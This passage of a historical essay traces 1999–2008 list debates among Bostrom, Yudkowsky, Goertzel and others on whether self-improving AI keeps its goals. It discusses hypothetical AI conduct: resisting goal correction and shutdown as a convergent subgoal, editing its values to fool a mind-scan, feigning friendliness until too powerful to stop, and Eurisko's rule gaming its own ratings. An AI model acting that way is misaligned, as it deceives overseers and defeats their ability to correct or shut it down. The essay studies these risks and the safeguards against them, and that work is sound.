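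Bostrom's second objection was that a rational agent maximises expected utility according to its present preferences. Someone with no preference for spending a lifetime searching for objective values would be irrational to do so. If they would rather play the video game *Duke Nukem*, and have considered the long-term consequences, then playing it is rational, though perhaps not noble.

This second objection is more serious because it exposes a premise that the derivation leaves out. Samael's painting machine could accept every line of the derivation and carry on painting, since nothing it does depends on which goals have value. The derivation can influence only an AI that already prefers more valuable actions to less valuable ones. That preference is itself a final goal, though a very abstract one, so the AI did not start without goals. A month later Yudkowsky separated the interim goal system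 from objective morality and described the earlier account as out of date. In the new account, the AI simply assumed that one option in every choice was "most correct", with "to the AI" as an optional addition, but it still had to be an AI that picked that option.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed less than they seemed to, since neither wanted to lock an advanced AI's goals in place. On 24 February, Bostrom proposed giving a superintelligence respect for human rights as a default value, and full control over its own motivations once it was intelligent enough not to make stupid mistakes. He thought that if there was an objective morality, the superintelligence would discover it and change its values anyway, and that coercions would be necessary only for early machines, such as a cleaning robot that shuts down when it is about to fall downstairs. Yudkowsky replied that he would be happy with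 this as an outcome of the debate. He expected an advanced AI to change its goals, whereas Bostrom expected that it "will not *want* to".

### Can a goal survive a redesign?

On 25 February Yudkowsky set objective morality aside and argued from how one would build a mind. He argued that an AI's choices follow from what it knows and how it reasons, so it can operate without initial goals, and its choices will change as it becomes more intelligent, even if only "in the third decimal place". He thought a superintelligence probably has no goal system at all, and he called an absolutely constant goal system "a chimera". Five months earlier he had told Harris that an AI without a goal would not even think.

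Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour means smart, purposeful action, and that nobody can describe purposeful action without mentioning a purpose. He imagined a shrewd military commander who feels no emotions but still has to know that the aim is to defeat the enemy.

Yudkowsky used "goal" to mean an object stored in the program and labelled as a goal, while Bostrom used it to mean whatever the system's behaviour aims at. Bostrom was right that an intelligent agent has goals in his sense, but it does not follow that those goals stay constant. If they are spread through everything the AI knows, they may shift whenever it learns something.

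In his message of 26 February, *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) then compared two imaginary AIs. He gave "Bostrum's AI" the initial goal of maximising joy, without justification, and gave his own AI an interim goal system that favoured pleasure over pain. Both had precautions such as "You are fallible" and "Don't harm humans". At first they make almost the same choices. Then each starts to redesign itself, and its goal system is one of the first things it replaces. Yudkowsky had just concluded that a goal system is a messy and inefficient way of storing decisions to avoid working them out again each time. His own AI translates its goals into the new system, because it has the reasons for them and can rebuild them. Bostrom's AI has no reasons for its goal, so it may treat the goal as a by-product of the old, inefficient design and leave it out. It might then keep running and assemble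 new goals from knowledge that nobody had selected for the purpose.

Half an hour later, in *Summary* (1999), Yudkowsky drew the moral that a programmer should justify an AI's goals and distribute them throughout its knowledge. A goal built this way "regenerates" if it is knocked out, whereas one that has merely been grafted on falls apart. This is reasonable engineering advice, and it does not depend on any view about morality. But the story does not show that Bostrom's AI would choose to drop its goal. An AI that wants to maximise joy and compares two new designs has good reason to prefer the one that will go on maximising joy. The AI in the story loses its goal by mistake, and whether an AI's goals can change without its choosing is a separate question. Yudkowsky admitted that if either designer had even vaguely tried to do the job properly, the AI would have "screamed for advice" before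 touching its goal system.

Brown worried instead that an AI might keep the wording of its values but come to interpret them differently. Brown described one that starts from "harming humans is wrong", extends this to all sentient life and then to all living things, and ends up willing to blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Nobody formulates their values perfectly the first time, so a mind more intelligent than its makers would eventually decide that some of its fundamental values needed changing.

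Bostrom asked what criteria it would use to decide that. "The same criteria you or I would use", Brown answered. Anyone who thinks deeply about their values finds conflicts and ambiguities in them, and over enough time adjusts even the most fundamental ones. Bostrom's remedy for the cows was to give the AI a desire to interpret its values as its creators had intended. This helps if the creators intended something definite, but many of them have not made up their minds about cows, so Brown's point still holds there.

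### RatioBot

By the end of February, Bostrom was claiming that people do not deliberately change their fundamental values, but change less fundamental ones, using the more fundamental ones as criteria. On 28 February, he wrote that fundamental values can also change, but not rationally, "except in the mind-scan situation" he had mentioned earlier.

Yudkowsky thought this plainly false, since it happens every time someone changes religion. His own fundamental values had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to "serve humanity", then to bringing about the Singularity and finally to "do what is right". Bostrom gave three answers on 1 March. First, values may change without anyone choosing it, as at puberty. Second, the values that people call fundamental are often closer to official policy than to what drives them, or everyone would be willing to suffer torment and death for them. Third, people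 whose supposedly fundamental values conflict have to settle on a weighted sum of them, which shows that the original values were not fundamental. He added that "do what is right" sounded almost like "do what is the best thing to do", which is vacuous.

With enough answers like these, no change could count against the claim. Bostrom had already written that he was almost tempted to define a fundamental value as a preference that one would not want to change. On that definition, nobody wants to change their fundamental values, but it is unclear whether anyone has any. Yudkowsky saw this, asked whether fundamental values were just "whatever values don't change", and challenged Bostrom to say what they consist of in a mind.

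On 3 March Bostrom responded by describing a simple machine called RatioBot, which moves around in a finite two-dimensional universe, a computer screen. It has a long list in which each line describes a possible state of the universe and assigns it a number. It also has a module that simulates every sequence of up to ten moves, compares the results with the list, and carries out the sequence that leads to the state with the highest number. A slightly smarter model, RatioBotII, has a third part that looks further ahead and gives this module suitable subgoals. The subgoals change as the robot plans, and the numbers on the list are its fundamental values. This definition of fundamental values does not depend on whether they ever change.

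Bostrom did not discuss what RatioBot would do if it could edit its list, but its three-line list is enough to work out the answer. Suppose the robot can paint the squares of its screen, which is now half red and half blue, and can also swap the numbers assigned to red and blue.

| State of the screen | Present list | List after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| All red | 10 | 0 |
| Half red, half blue | 5 | 5 |
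| All blue | 0 | 10 |

If the robot keeps its present list, it will paint the screen red, which that list scores at 10. If it swaps the numbers, it will paint the screen blue, which the present list scores at 0, so the robot refuses to make the swap. A robot that scored each future by the list it would have at the time would give both options 10 and have no reason to prefer either. It would also write 1,000 on every line if given the chance. So the refusal depends on the robot using its present list to judge what it would do with another one.

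In general, let *U* be the present list and *U′* any other, and let *s* with a list's name below it be the state that the robot brings about when it follows that list. Then

$$U(s_U) \ge U(s_{U'})$$

because the robot following *U* picks the best state within its reach as *U* measures it. No edit can improve on that, provided the edit affects the world only through what the robot does later.

That condition probably fails in the mind-scan case. Bostrom's later messages do not describe the case again, but its name suggests that somebody can read the agent's mind and treats it according to the values found there. Suppose a stronger machine inspects RatioBot's list and, if red is rated highest, destroys the robot and paints the screen blue. If RatioBot keeps its list, the screen ends up blue, which is worth 0. If it raises the number for the mixed screen to 20 before the inspection, the other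 machine leaves it alone and the screen stays half red, which is worth 5 on the original list. The robot should make the edit, for the same reason that it refused the swap. The neighbour's offer to paint the town works the same way.

RatioBot as Bostrom described it could do none of this. Its list describes states of the screen but is not itself on the screen. If a programmer rewrote the numbers overnight, the robot would not resist, and it would follow the new ones in the morning. Even if one square of the screen were a switch that swapped the numbers, the robot might step on it while taking a short cut. Its simulation would include the sequence "step on the switch, then paint everything red", which ends in a red screen and scores 10. The simulation would not account for the possibility that the robot might make a new plan after the swap. To protect its goal, the robot must represent the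 list as a part of the world that can change, and predict that its later choices will depend on the list.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that the human mind does not work like this. He argued that people have innate desires, which do not change, and purposes, which can override those desires. A purpose is a proposition like any other, and a person can rationally give it up when its justification fails. Bostrom agreed that human minds are not like RatioBot. But when Yudkowsky asked whether he thought his fundamental values were true, Bostrom answered that he did not understand the sentence.

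Yudkowsky and Bostrom's disagreement depends on whether an AI treats its goals as claims about what is right. If it does, new evidence can overturn them, and Yudkowsky's predictions follow. The numbers in a machine like RatioBot are not claims about anything, so no evidence can show them to be wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that any goals people programmed in would be wrong and that the AI would eventually replace them, whatever its makers did. Bostrom called this an open question. He had already granted that human-level AIs without a clear structure of values could replace their goals, and he thought that with enough care people could probably avoid mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate humanity.

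### How each position ended up

Bostrom published his side of the argument in 2003 in a short paper on the ethics of advanced AI, where he no longer relied on a definition. He argued that an agent whose top goal is X will not rationally make itself want Y instead if it thinks the change would make X less likely, because it judges its options by the goals it has at the time. The condition about X becoming less likely allows for exceptions such as the mind-scan. Bostrom concluded that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly, or at least will not deliberately get rid of its friendliness. The same reasoning applies to bad goals, so the paperclip maximiser, which also appears in the paper, has no more reason to give up its goal than the friendly AI has.

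Yudkowsky had come to agree by then. In a message from September 2000 that is evidently his, he considered what an AI with the goal of being friendly to humans would do if humans got in its way. He argued that it would remove the interference and not the humans, since removing them would be a case of "a subgoal stomping on a supergoal". The AI in this example keeps the goal it was given, and that goal governs everything else. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) made friendliness the only top-level goal and self-improvement a means to it. He kept part of the interim system, in that the AI was to treat its programmers' description of friendliness as an approximation that the programmers could correct.

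By February 2002 a correspondent was putting Yudkowsky's old argument to him, maintaining that an AI with curiosity, general intelligence and self-awareness could not stay friendly. The reply was again evidently Yudkowsky's, and in it he guessed that the next objection would be that a self-aware AI could redesign its own goal system. In 1999 he had called an absolutely constant goal system a chimera, but in 2004 he listed keeping a well-specified invariant in a self-modifying goal system among the technical problems of Friendly AI and described it as relatively straightforward in theory.

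In 2008, Yudkowsky revisited the derivation in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias. He now thought its flaw was an assumption he had never examined, that every sufficiently intelligent mind would feel compelled to do whatever is right. Bostrom had questioned that assumption in December 1998, writing that a superintelligence should be able to recognise what is good, but that whether it is motivated to act on this "is a different question".

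## How could an AI value survival without being selfish?

By 2001 Yudkowsky accepted that an AI with almost any goal would have some reason to keep running. But he thought people wrongly took this to mean that it would look after itself as a person does. On 18 April he posted *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) to the Extropians list, announcing a draft of his answer. The draft was about Friendly AI, his term for AI that benefits people and continues to do so as it improves itself. He had planned it as a "small subpaper" of "Coding a Transhuman AI", but after eight months it was more than twice as long as the rest of that essay. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI*, came out in June.

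In Yudkowsky's proposed design, the AI values each subgoal by what that subgoal leads to. In his example, taking an action scores 23.75 and not taking it scores 8.94, a gain of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to that action is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the gain from the action later falls to 10.06, the value of the event falls to 8.35. Subgoals only save work, because an AI with enough computing power could score every action directly by its final goal. Such an AI would not have survival as a goal, but it would still avoid most actions that led to its destruction.

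### Where selfishness comes from

Yudkowsky used "selfishness" for any set of goals that centres on whoever has them. He argued that people have such goals because natural selection works mainly on individuals. Even kindness to children, relatives and trading partners evolved because it helped the genes of the one being kind. Human goals are much the same from person to person, but they contain the word "I", which refers to someone different in each case. A programmer writing an AI's goals need not include that word. Yudkowsky therefore described a self-centred goal system as "something that's added, not something that's taken away".

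A selfless person overrides an interest in their own welfare, so one might worry that the interest will return, but the AI in the book has no such interest. If someone asked it about its own welfare, it would reply, "The welfare of what?" An older AI would understand the question but would find it no more persuasive.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI that constantly improves itself need not come to value itself. Many of his own plans depended on his computer, he wrote, but he did not value the computer for its own sake. He added that if thinking about oneself were enough to produce selfishness, the AI would come to value its goal system, the part that refers to itself, and not the whole machine. People care about the whole person because the whole person is what reproduces. This second argument is speculative, since nobody knows which part of itself such an AI would come to value, but the first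 is enough to show that self-improvement doesn't have to lead to selfishness.

Yudkowsky did not think that breeding AIs by artificial evolution would necessarily produce a survival instinct either. Suppose that programmers make random changes to a population of chess programs and keep the ones that win. The games endanger the pawns but never the program's memory, so the programs would evolve an instinct to protect their pawns but not their memory. A program that won because it wanted to reproduce would eventually give way to one that simply wanted to win. The result would be different if the programs had to compete directly for survival, and he considered evolution too dangerous to use.

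### Hitting back

The book's main example is retaliation. When a person is punched in the nose, their blood races and they clench their fists before they have thought about it. A young AI would have no such reaction. It would notice that a fist had hit its nose, consider that this might happen again, and perhaps decide to stand somewhere else.

If the AI knows that people act for reasons, it will realise that the fist would follow it if it moved. It can then try to block the punch, change the attacker's decision, or remove the motive behind that decision. Yudkowsky imagined it asking whether the punch was necessary for some reason: "Should I be punching myself in the nose every so often?" After its programmers explained that it should not, it might ask the attacker to stop wanting the AI to be punched.

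Hitting back is a much less obvious solution. It hurts a person, which the AI has no reason to want, and Yudkowsky compared it to changing one's shirt in response to a fire alarm. The AI would have to understand that the attacker is opposing it, as in a game of chess, and that people are less likely to hit someone who may hit back, before it could conclude that a punch now might prevent punches later. Even then, it might decide against hitting back, because onlookers would probably shout "Kill the AI!"

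People often told Yudkowsky that if the AI worked out that retaliating is sometimes useful, it would turn this conclusion into an instinct, because instincts are more efficient. He agreed that this is true for humans. The instinct to retaliate evolved long before general intelligence, and a brain whose cells fire about 200 times a second has to prepare its reactions in advance. But a computer that takes two billion steps a second can almost instantly repeat a line of reasoning it has already worked through. An instinct might save it a millisecond, making it between 0.01% and 1% faster.

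In return, the AI would hit back in cases where its reasoning would have told it not to, such as when the blow came from a toddler or from someone having a seizure. If *d* is what the instinct gains per punch, *f* the fraction of punches to which hitting back is a mistake, and *L* the average loss from such a mistake, the AI should adopt the instinct only if

$$d > fL$$

If saving a millisecond is worth 1 and a mistaken blow does 100,000 worth of harm, the instinct does more harm than good once more than one punch in 100,000 is mistaken. Making retaliation a final goal would be worse, because the AI would then look for opportunities to retaliate. The AI judges these changes by its present goals, which is also why RatioBot would refuse to swap the numbers on its list.

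The argument holds for speed, but an instinct can also deter attacks. In discussing friendship, Yudkowsky pointed out that people prefer allies who will stand by them even when they gain nothing by it. Similarly, an attacker may avoid someone known to hit back whatever the consequences, and choose a victim who would first calculate whether to retaliate. If others could see that an AI had an instinct to retaliate, *d* would include all the attacks this prevented, which might be worth far more than a millisecond. The AI's present goals could then give it a reason to make retaliation automatic. Yudkowsky did not apply his remark about friendship to this case.

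An AI could also pick up the habit by imitation. In a footnote, Yudkowsky acknowledged that a fairly stupid AI might copy "punch back" from human literature, or might burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it any more. This possibility is more serious for today's language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing.

### Survival without self-interest

The same reasoning applies to survival. Yudkowsky described an AI that controls a city's traffic and needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to predict congestion. Someone who hates technology removes one gigabyte. The AI has a reason to object because it needs the memory to manage traffic. It may not distinguish between an attack on itself and an attack on the city's traffic control.

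Another of his examples is an AI that trips over a banana peel while crossing a room and breaks a toe. Looking after the toe would seem like self-concern from the outside, but the AI need not feel pain to do it. It can reason that putting weight on the fracture would make it worse and make other rooms harder to cross, so it should have the toe repaired as soon as possible.

An AI that valued its survival only in this way would have no reason to make survival a final goal. If it did, it would preserve itself even when its destruction would better serve its present goals, for example when a more capable AI with the same goals needed its hardware. As with retaliation, the change would gain a tiny amount of speed but could lead to an enormous loss. The exception about deterrence also applies, since people might hesitate to attack a machine they knew would defend itself whatever the consequences.

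Eleven years before Bostrom, Yudkowsky called subgoals such as survival "convergent" in much the same sense. He thought the underlying subgoal was for the future to contain an effective agent with the same goals as the AI, the condition he had written as a line of code for den Otter. An agent with those goals that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would do equally well. Surviving is merely a simple way for the AI to ensure that such an agent exists.

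He also gave exceptions. An AI whose final goal is to terminate itself will not try to survive. An AI whose goal needs to be achieved only once will not try to survive after it succeeds, provided nothing can undo the result. In a footnote, he speculated that such an AI might then fall idle, pursue a leftover subgoal, or act at random in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit". He also wrote that being convergent gives a subgoal no "magical powers" over the goal it serves.

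He wanted programmers to make use of the convergent subgoals of self-improvement and curiosity. The subgoals he wanted them to avoid included preserving the AI's present final goals and turning human bodies into computing material. He did not list survival in either group.

### What does "intrinsically" add?

In February 2002 John K Clark argued on the Extropians list that an AI must care about its own existence directly. As Yudkowsky quoted him on 17 February, Clark reasoned that any AI worthy of the name can improve itself, and so can also destroy itself. He concluded that a successful AI must be hardwired at the lowest level to feel that improving itself is good and destroying itself is bad, and that it would not find questions of survival boring.

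Yudkowsky complained that nobody in the discussion was distinguishing supergoals from subgoals, and that "People are asking the same questions they were asking in 1999." Eugene Leitl replied that Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's pet project, that most people outside his circle had not heard of it, and that Friendliness seemed to Leitl "a mythical property". Yudkowsky answered the next day that he had expected people to find the distinction useful whatever they thought an AI would do. He then quoted a new sentence from Clark, which said that the goal hierarchy won't matter unless the AI feels that its existence is "intrinsically more desirable than its oblivion", and responded only by asking, "What is the word 'intrinsically' doing in this sentence?"

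Clark was right that a self-modifying AI needs some reason not to delete itself. But an AI whose final goal is to help people already has one, since it could not help anyone after deleting itself. Valuing survival "intrinsically" makes a difference only when the AI's destruction would serve its final goal better than its survival, as with the chess program that had a stronger replacement. Clark's AI would have a reason to refuse such a replacement, while an AI that valued survival only as a subgoal would accept it.

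Clark also gives a reason for the AI to value its existence, which is that its other goals won't matter without it. That reason supports treating survival as a subgoal.

Clark's view is stronger for an AI too limited to foresee what a change to its code will do. Such an AI might destroy itself before it had worked out why it shouldn't, and a built-in aversion would protect it. But so would a built-in rule against risky changes. Yudkowsky had proposed such a rule for the goal system, which barred the AI from making changes whose results it could not predict. The programmers would explain the rule to the AI as a precaution, which it could relax as its predictions improved. An early AI may therefore need some caution that it has not reasoned out, but it does not need to value its existence as an end in itself.

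### Would it pursue its own pleasure instead?

Den Otter had argued that everyone is really after pleasure, and people often told Yudkowsky that every superintelligence would likewise maximise its own pleasure, since this was the only rational thing to do. If so, a superintelligence would have a selfish reason to survive after all. A stronger version of the claim does not mention feelings. It holds that any AI must have some indicator of success, and that the AI's real goal will become raising the indicator instead of achieving what it was supposed to measure. This is called wireheading, after stories in which people wire electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains.

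Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a counter that goes up whenever it achieves a goal. On the wireheading theory, the AI would consume solar systems to store larger and larger numbers. He asked why the replacement would stop at the counter. If an indicator of success always replaces success, then the AI's belief about the counter should replace the counter, and the AI would only need to believe that it was storing large numbers. This is a good question, but it does not refute the theory, because the replacement could stop at whatever quantity the AI's decisions depend on.

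His main reply was that the AI uses its present goals to choose between futures. If it foresees a future in which its goal system has broken down and it experiences huge amounts of pleasure, it thinks "Uh oh" and not "Oh boy!", because nobody in that future is achieving its present goals. The January 1997 message, probably Bostrom's, had made the same point about a system whose goal was to solve a problem in the outside world.

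The reply therefore depends on what the goal is about. Eurisko, an early program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, shows what can happen otherwise. It invented rules of thumb and rated their worth. One new rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible rating, and Lenat's team could not see why. They found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program produced a valuable conjecture. The team had to put part of the code where the program could not change it.

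Yudkowsky regarded this as a mistake that a more mature AI would foresee and recognise as bad. But it could do so only if it had a standard other than the ratings. If it went by the ratings alone, greater intelligence would only make it better at raising them. Yudkowsky's design was meant to supply another standard. He warned against an AI that represents its aim as "the content of concept G0025", since it could succeed by changing that content. He thought it should instead represent its aim as something outside itself, which its own description only approximates. That is a reasonable defence for an AI with such an aim, but it does not show that every AI would have one.

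### Can a subgoal overthrow the goal it serves?

This was probably the question people asked Yudkowsky most often. He used the term "subgoal stomp" for an AI pursuing a subgoal in a way that defeats the goal behind it. His everyday examples were putting on shoes before socks and finishing a tower of blocks with the block from the bottom. In late April 2001, John Marlow joked on the list that the only way to get rid of some problems was to get rid of humans. "Why, look, it's a subgoal stomping on a supergoal," Yudkowsky replied, with links to his draft. When Marlow kept joking, Yudkowsky insisted that this was not a plausible failure for the kind of AI he had described.

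Yudkowsky's standard example was the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, a version of Minsky's story in which the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers and kills everyone. In the glossary, he recalled first hearing it from Minsky, with slightly different phrasing.

Yudkowsky thought this could happen in two ways. In one, the AI's final goal is to benefit people, and it wants the proof only because somebody asked for it, but it does not look far enough ahead to see what its plan would do to them. He was not very worried about this. A simple check on how many grams of matter a plan affects would prompt the AI to think harder about it, and an AI able to convert the solar system should be intelligent enough to notice that people live there. Programmers would also see many smaller mistakes of the same type first.

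The other way is to make the proof the AI's final goal, which Yudkowsky said would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". The programmers want the proof as a subgoal, along with many other things, and would not kill six billion people to get it. If they give the AI only the proof as a goal, no subgoal has overridden its final goal. Taking the solar system apart to build more computers serves that goal, even if the computers improve the chance of success only slightly, because nothing in the goal counts against it.

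The subgoal of survival would be just as dangerous in this AI. It would use any means of staying on that made a proof more likely than if it were switched off, regardless of the effect on anyone else. It has no survival instinct and no concept of its own welfare, but people trying to switch it off would see almost the same behavior as if it had both. Some animals risk their lives for their young because other instincts limit their instinct to survive. This AI has no comparable limit, except that it would give way to a machine more likely to find the proof.

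The goal can be mundane. Yudkowsky mentioned a traffic controller that values only smooth traffic and might start running over pedestrians to speed it up. He described it as an ordinary traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad", rather than a fanatic that thought traffic more important than people.

He also expected that a mature AI whose goals had gone wrong would realise its programmers were now in its way, and would pretend to be Friendly until it was too powerful for them to stop. It might instead offer a bargain, agreeing to be stored on disk until it could receive the rights of a citizen. Whether it preferred to bargain would depend partly on how it valued a small share of the solar system. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, a guaranteed one six-billionth share would be worth the same to it as a one in six billion chance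 of getting everything, so it would fight if its chance of winning were any higher than that. An instinct to avoid being switched off would be easier to deal with, because a machine that panicked at the sight of the switch would reveal the problem.

So Yudkowsky's argument against selfishness shows that the danger comes from the final goal, not that an AI would be safe to switch off. He drew this conclusion himself, writing that convergent subgoals were the main reason to make sure the first superintelligent AI was Friendly.

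### Unity of will

If the final goal is good, the lack of selfishness is an advantage, because the AI can agree with its programmers about how far to trust it. Yudkowsky called this "unity of will". When John Doe tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is to look out for John Doe, she takes him to mean that everybody should look out for themselves, and the two may end up in conflict. But if they are judging whether a third person is trustworthy, they can compare evidence and will probably agree. A Friendly AI could judge itself as it would judge a third person. If it looked at the code of a similar AI, it would call that AI "new and untested" and recommend safeguards, and it has no reason to judge its own code differently.

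The AI could even help design safeguards against its future self. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance that a later version will go wrong. A safeguard loses 1 unit of value by getting in the way if the later version is Friendly, and prevents a loss of 100 units if that version is not. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 100, or 5 units, and the expected loss is 0.95 × 1, or 0.95 units, so the AI should agree to the safeguard. An AI that wanted power for its own sake might refuse, since it would be helping others to restrain it.

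As one safeguard, Yudkowsky proposed a rule that the AI must never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. Hiding something might be right in exceptional cases, such as when the programmers were about to make a terrible mistake. But a young AI that believed it was in such a case would more likely have gone wrong itself, and it could see this in advance. The AI could therefore help build what he called a "poor man's flight recorder", which writes a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to storage that the AI cannot alter. The record would show an intention to hide something before the AI could act on it.

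Correcting the final goal is harder, because an AI that is certain of its goals will refuse the change, as RatioBot would. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI with three final goals stops its programmers from removing one of them. Goodwill towards the programmers does not help unless it is part of those goals.

His solution relied on the part of the interim goal system that he had kept. If the AI regards its final goals as only an approximation to Friendliness, it can treat what the programmers say as evidence. In his example, the AI is 90% sure that something is Friendly. The programmers almost never call a Friendly thing unFriendly, doing so once in 10,000 cases, and they catch 90% of the unFriendly things. If they now object, the probability that they are right is

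$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.999$$

An AI may start out fairly confident and end up almost certain that it was wrong. It has a reason to let people correct it, just as someone looking for a street has a reason to listen to a local. Later models of an AI that accepts shutdown use similar reasoning.

The result depends on the AI's assumptions about its programmers. If it thought they raised objections at random, it would learn nothing from their objection. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to complain as much as possible if it expected a catastrophe, but still follow the programmers' decisions, because it was more likely than they were to be mistaken. He warned that calling the strength of a goal a "probability" does not make it one. The AI has to be uncertain about what would be Friendly and regard the programmers as good judges of that. An AI that is uncertain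 only about how to prove the Riemann hypothesis will listen to them about mathematics but still stop them from switching it off.

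## Could an AI's goals change without its choosing it?

In Yudkowsky's 1999 comparison of two AIs, the one with an unjustified goal lost it by accident while redesigning itself. RatioBot's reason for refusing to edit its list doesn't protect against such accidents, because an agent's present goals can lead it to avoid a change only if it foresees the change and understands its effects. Critics of Friendly AI described several ways goals might change without the AI choosing it. Errors might build up over many revisions, or the AI might have no explicit goal to guard. Even if every AI kept its goals, copies with different goals might come to outnumber the original.

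### The ninety-ninth generation

Yudkowsky raised a version of the problem himself in *Frontiers of Friendly AI* (2000). He pointed out that most of what an AI learns concerns its subgoals. The best way to play chess is much the same whether the player's final goal is friendly or hostile. An AI would therefore build up detail around its subgoals while its final goal stayed "crystalline and brittle". He asked whether later versions of the AI would then start to put the subgoals ahead of the final goal, and held back his own solution to see whether any subscriber could find it.

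Goertzel took up the question in January 2001, after reading an early version of Yudkowsky's paper on Friendly AI. In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, Goertzel (2001) told Yudkowsky that the paper made a very good case that AIs would be free of human aggression and jealousy, but a weaker one that they would stay friendly. He guessed that indifference to humans would become "an inexorable attractor", a state that a system reaches from many different starting points. In experiments with genetic algorithms, which breed candidate solutions to a problem over many generations, he had found that the starting point hardly mattered. He expected AIs to find one another more interesting than people, so that friendliness to humans would gradually slip down their list of priorities.

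Yudkowsky asked what forces would create this attractor. He thought programmers should make the first self-copying AIs Friendly enough to want their offspring to be Friendly too. Goertzel strongly suspected that those AIs would be like that, but added, "I sort of doubt that this will still be true of the 99'th generation".

Suppose each revision has a 99% chance of leaving the goal intact. The chance that the goal survives 99 revisions is then 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. To be 99% sure that the goal survives them all, the AI would have to keep the risk in each revision to about one in 10,000. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with every revision, because a more intelligent AI makes fewer mistakes, the total risk stays below 2% however many revisions follow. So it matters whether the AI gets better at checking its work faster than the work gets harder to check.

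Goertzel gave the best statement of the objection in *Novamente goal system* (March 2002), a draft section of a book about his Novamente project. He imagined an AI that revises itself while trying to stay Friendly, but makes a small error that leaves it slightly worse at telling what is Friendly. It then uses this poorer judgement to check its next revision. Goertzel thought such an error was almost inevitable at some point, and asked how likely it was that the AI would become less and less Friendly as a result.

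One can model this by letting *eₙ* be the distance between the AI's idea of Friendliness after *n* revisions and the idea it started with. Each revision adds a new error *δ* and carries over the old one, multiplied by *k*:

$$e_{n+1} = k\,e_n + \delta$$

If the AI judges each revision only by its current idea, nothing corrects the old errors, and *k* is 1. After 100 revisions the distance is 100*δ* if the errors all point the same way, and typically about 10*δ* if their directions are random. If a distorted idea also makes the AI a worse judge, *k* is greater than 1, and at 1.1 the distance after 100 revisions is about 138,000*δ*. But if the AI can compare its idea with something that does not drift, and removes a tenth of the old error each time, *k* is 0.9 and the distance never exceeds 10*δ*.

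Goertzel considered giving the AI an extra goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change substantially. He doubted this would work, because every concept in a mind gets its meaning from the others. The part of the program labelled Friendliness could look the same after a revision even though everything connected to it had changed. He suggested that the AI should instead keep dealing with Friendly people, since people who often talk to one another tend to keep the same definitions, though he did not think this was certain to work either. In the model, these people would keep *k* below 1 only as long as they could tell that the AI had gone wrong and it still listened to them.

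### Weather systems and minds

The dispute continued on SL4 in May 2002, in a thread about the stability of supergoals. In a message Yudkowsky quoted in his reply of 3 May, Goertzel argued that it is hard to predict from first principles whether a complex nonlinear system will be stable. People had made plausible informal arguments about the stability of the weather until the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. Goertzel suspected that the real study of goal systems would begin only when researchers could experiment with AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

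Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong way to look at a Friendly AI, because the process involves an intelligence that makes choices. He argued that anyone who regards a mind's self-improvement as random drift will overlook "the forces that make it more than random drift". In his view, if an observer saw only a nonlinear dynamic in the finished AI, and not a mind that understood philosophy and was trying to improve itself, its designers had "screwed up the job completely". He found it more useful to compare building a Friendly AI to creating one's own philosophy than to commanding a person or making a tool, but warned that the builders could not rely on any of these comparisons.

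An AI could be both a system whose goals tend to drift and an agent that corrects the drift, much as a car on a windy road would soon leave it without a driver to correct its course. Goertzel's comparison with the weather does not show that an AI's goals would be unstable, because many complex systems are stable. But an AI that tries to keep its goals may still fail, since it can correct only the errors it notices. The hardest errors for it to notice are those in the part of it that looks for errors, and Yudkowsky's reply does not address them.

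In an essay from the same month, Goertzel (2002) wrote that nobody had the mathematics or the science to estimate how likely unintended goal change was. He intuitively thought the probability was "extremely high", and he took Yudkowsky to think it was fairly low. He also argued from his theory of mind, in which abstract concepts sit above concrete ones and control them. He expected self-modification to push any mind towards this arrangement. Yudkowsky's design put a concrete value, Friendliness to humans, at the top and derived more general values from it, so Goertzel expected an AI to overturn the hierarchy before long. He thought a hierarchy with "value life" at the top would be more likely to last, but valuing human life might then be only one of many derived rules, with about the same status that valuing cows has among people.

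Goertzel acknowledged that this theory was only a hypothesis. It is also not very reassuring, because the values it treats as stable give humans no special place.

On 19 February 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that he feared an AI's goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable" without additional design work, even where people would regard them as stupid and wrong. He therefore wanted the AI to treat its goals as an approximation that its programmers could correct. By December 2008, he had come to expect an AI's values to drift and then become stable. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes an AI whose builders have only shallow insights. It improves itself haphazardly, and some of these changes may alter its values. Once it becomes intelligent enough to guarantee the results of its changes, its values "freeze (forever)".

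With this later view, he gave up much of what he had said against Goertzel, at least for AIs that are not carefully built. The view also changes what the goal-preservation argument implies. If an AI's goals drift before it can protect them, it will protect whatever goals it ends up with, and the programmers' choice of a harmless goal may matter little.

Goertzel (2008) used the term "goal drift" in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, where he announced a paper on the problem. The paper treats each self-modification as a function applied to the result of the last one, and draws on the mathematics of random functions applied repeatedly. Goertzel warned readers that, despite the equations, he had not proved anything. He suggested that important human goals might plausibly survive, but did not settle how severe drift would be in practice.

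In a comment, Nick Tarleton questioned giving an AI a separate goal of keeping its goals. He argued that if programmers can foresee situations in which abandoning a goal will look deceptively good, the AI can foresee them too and be wary of them. An extra goal would also compete with the original one for resources. And in the rare cases where an agent best serves its goal, G, by giving it up, Tarleton asked, "why should it maintain G?" This is a good reply to the proposal, but it assumes that the AI can foresee its mistakes, and the AI in Goertzel's March 2002 example does not notice the ones it makes.

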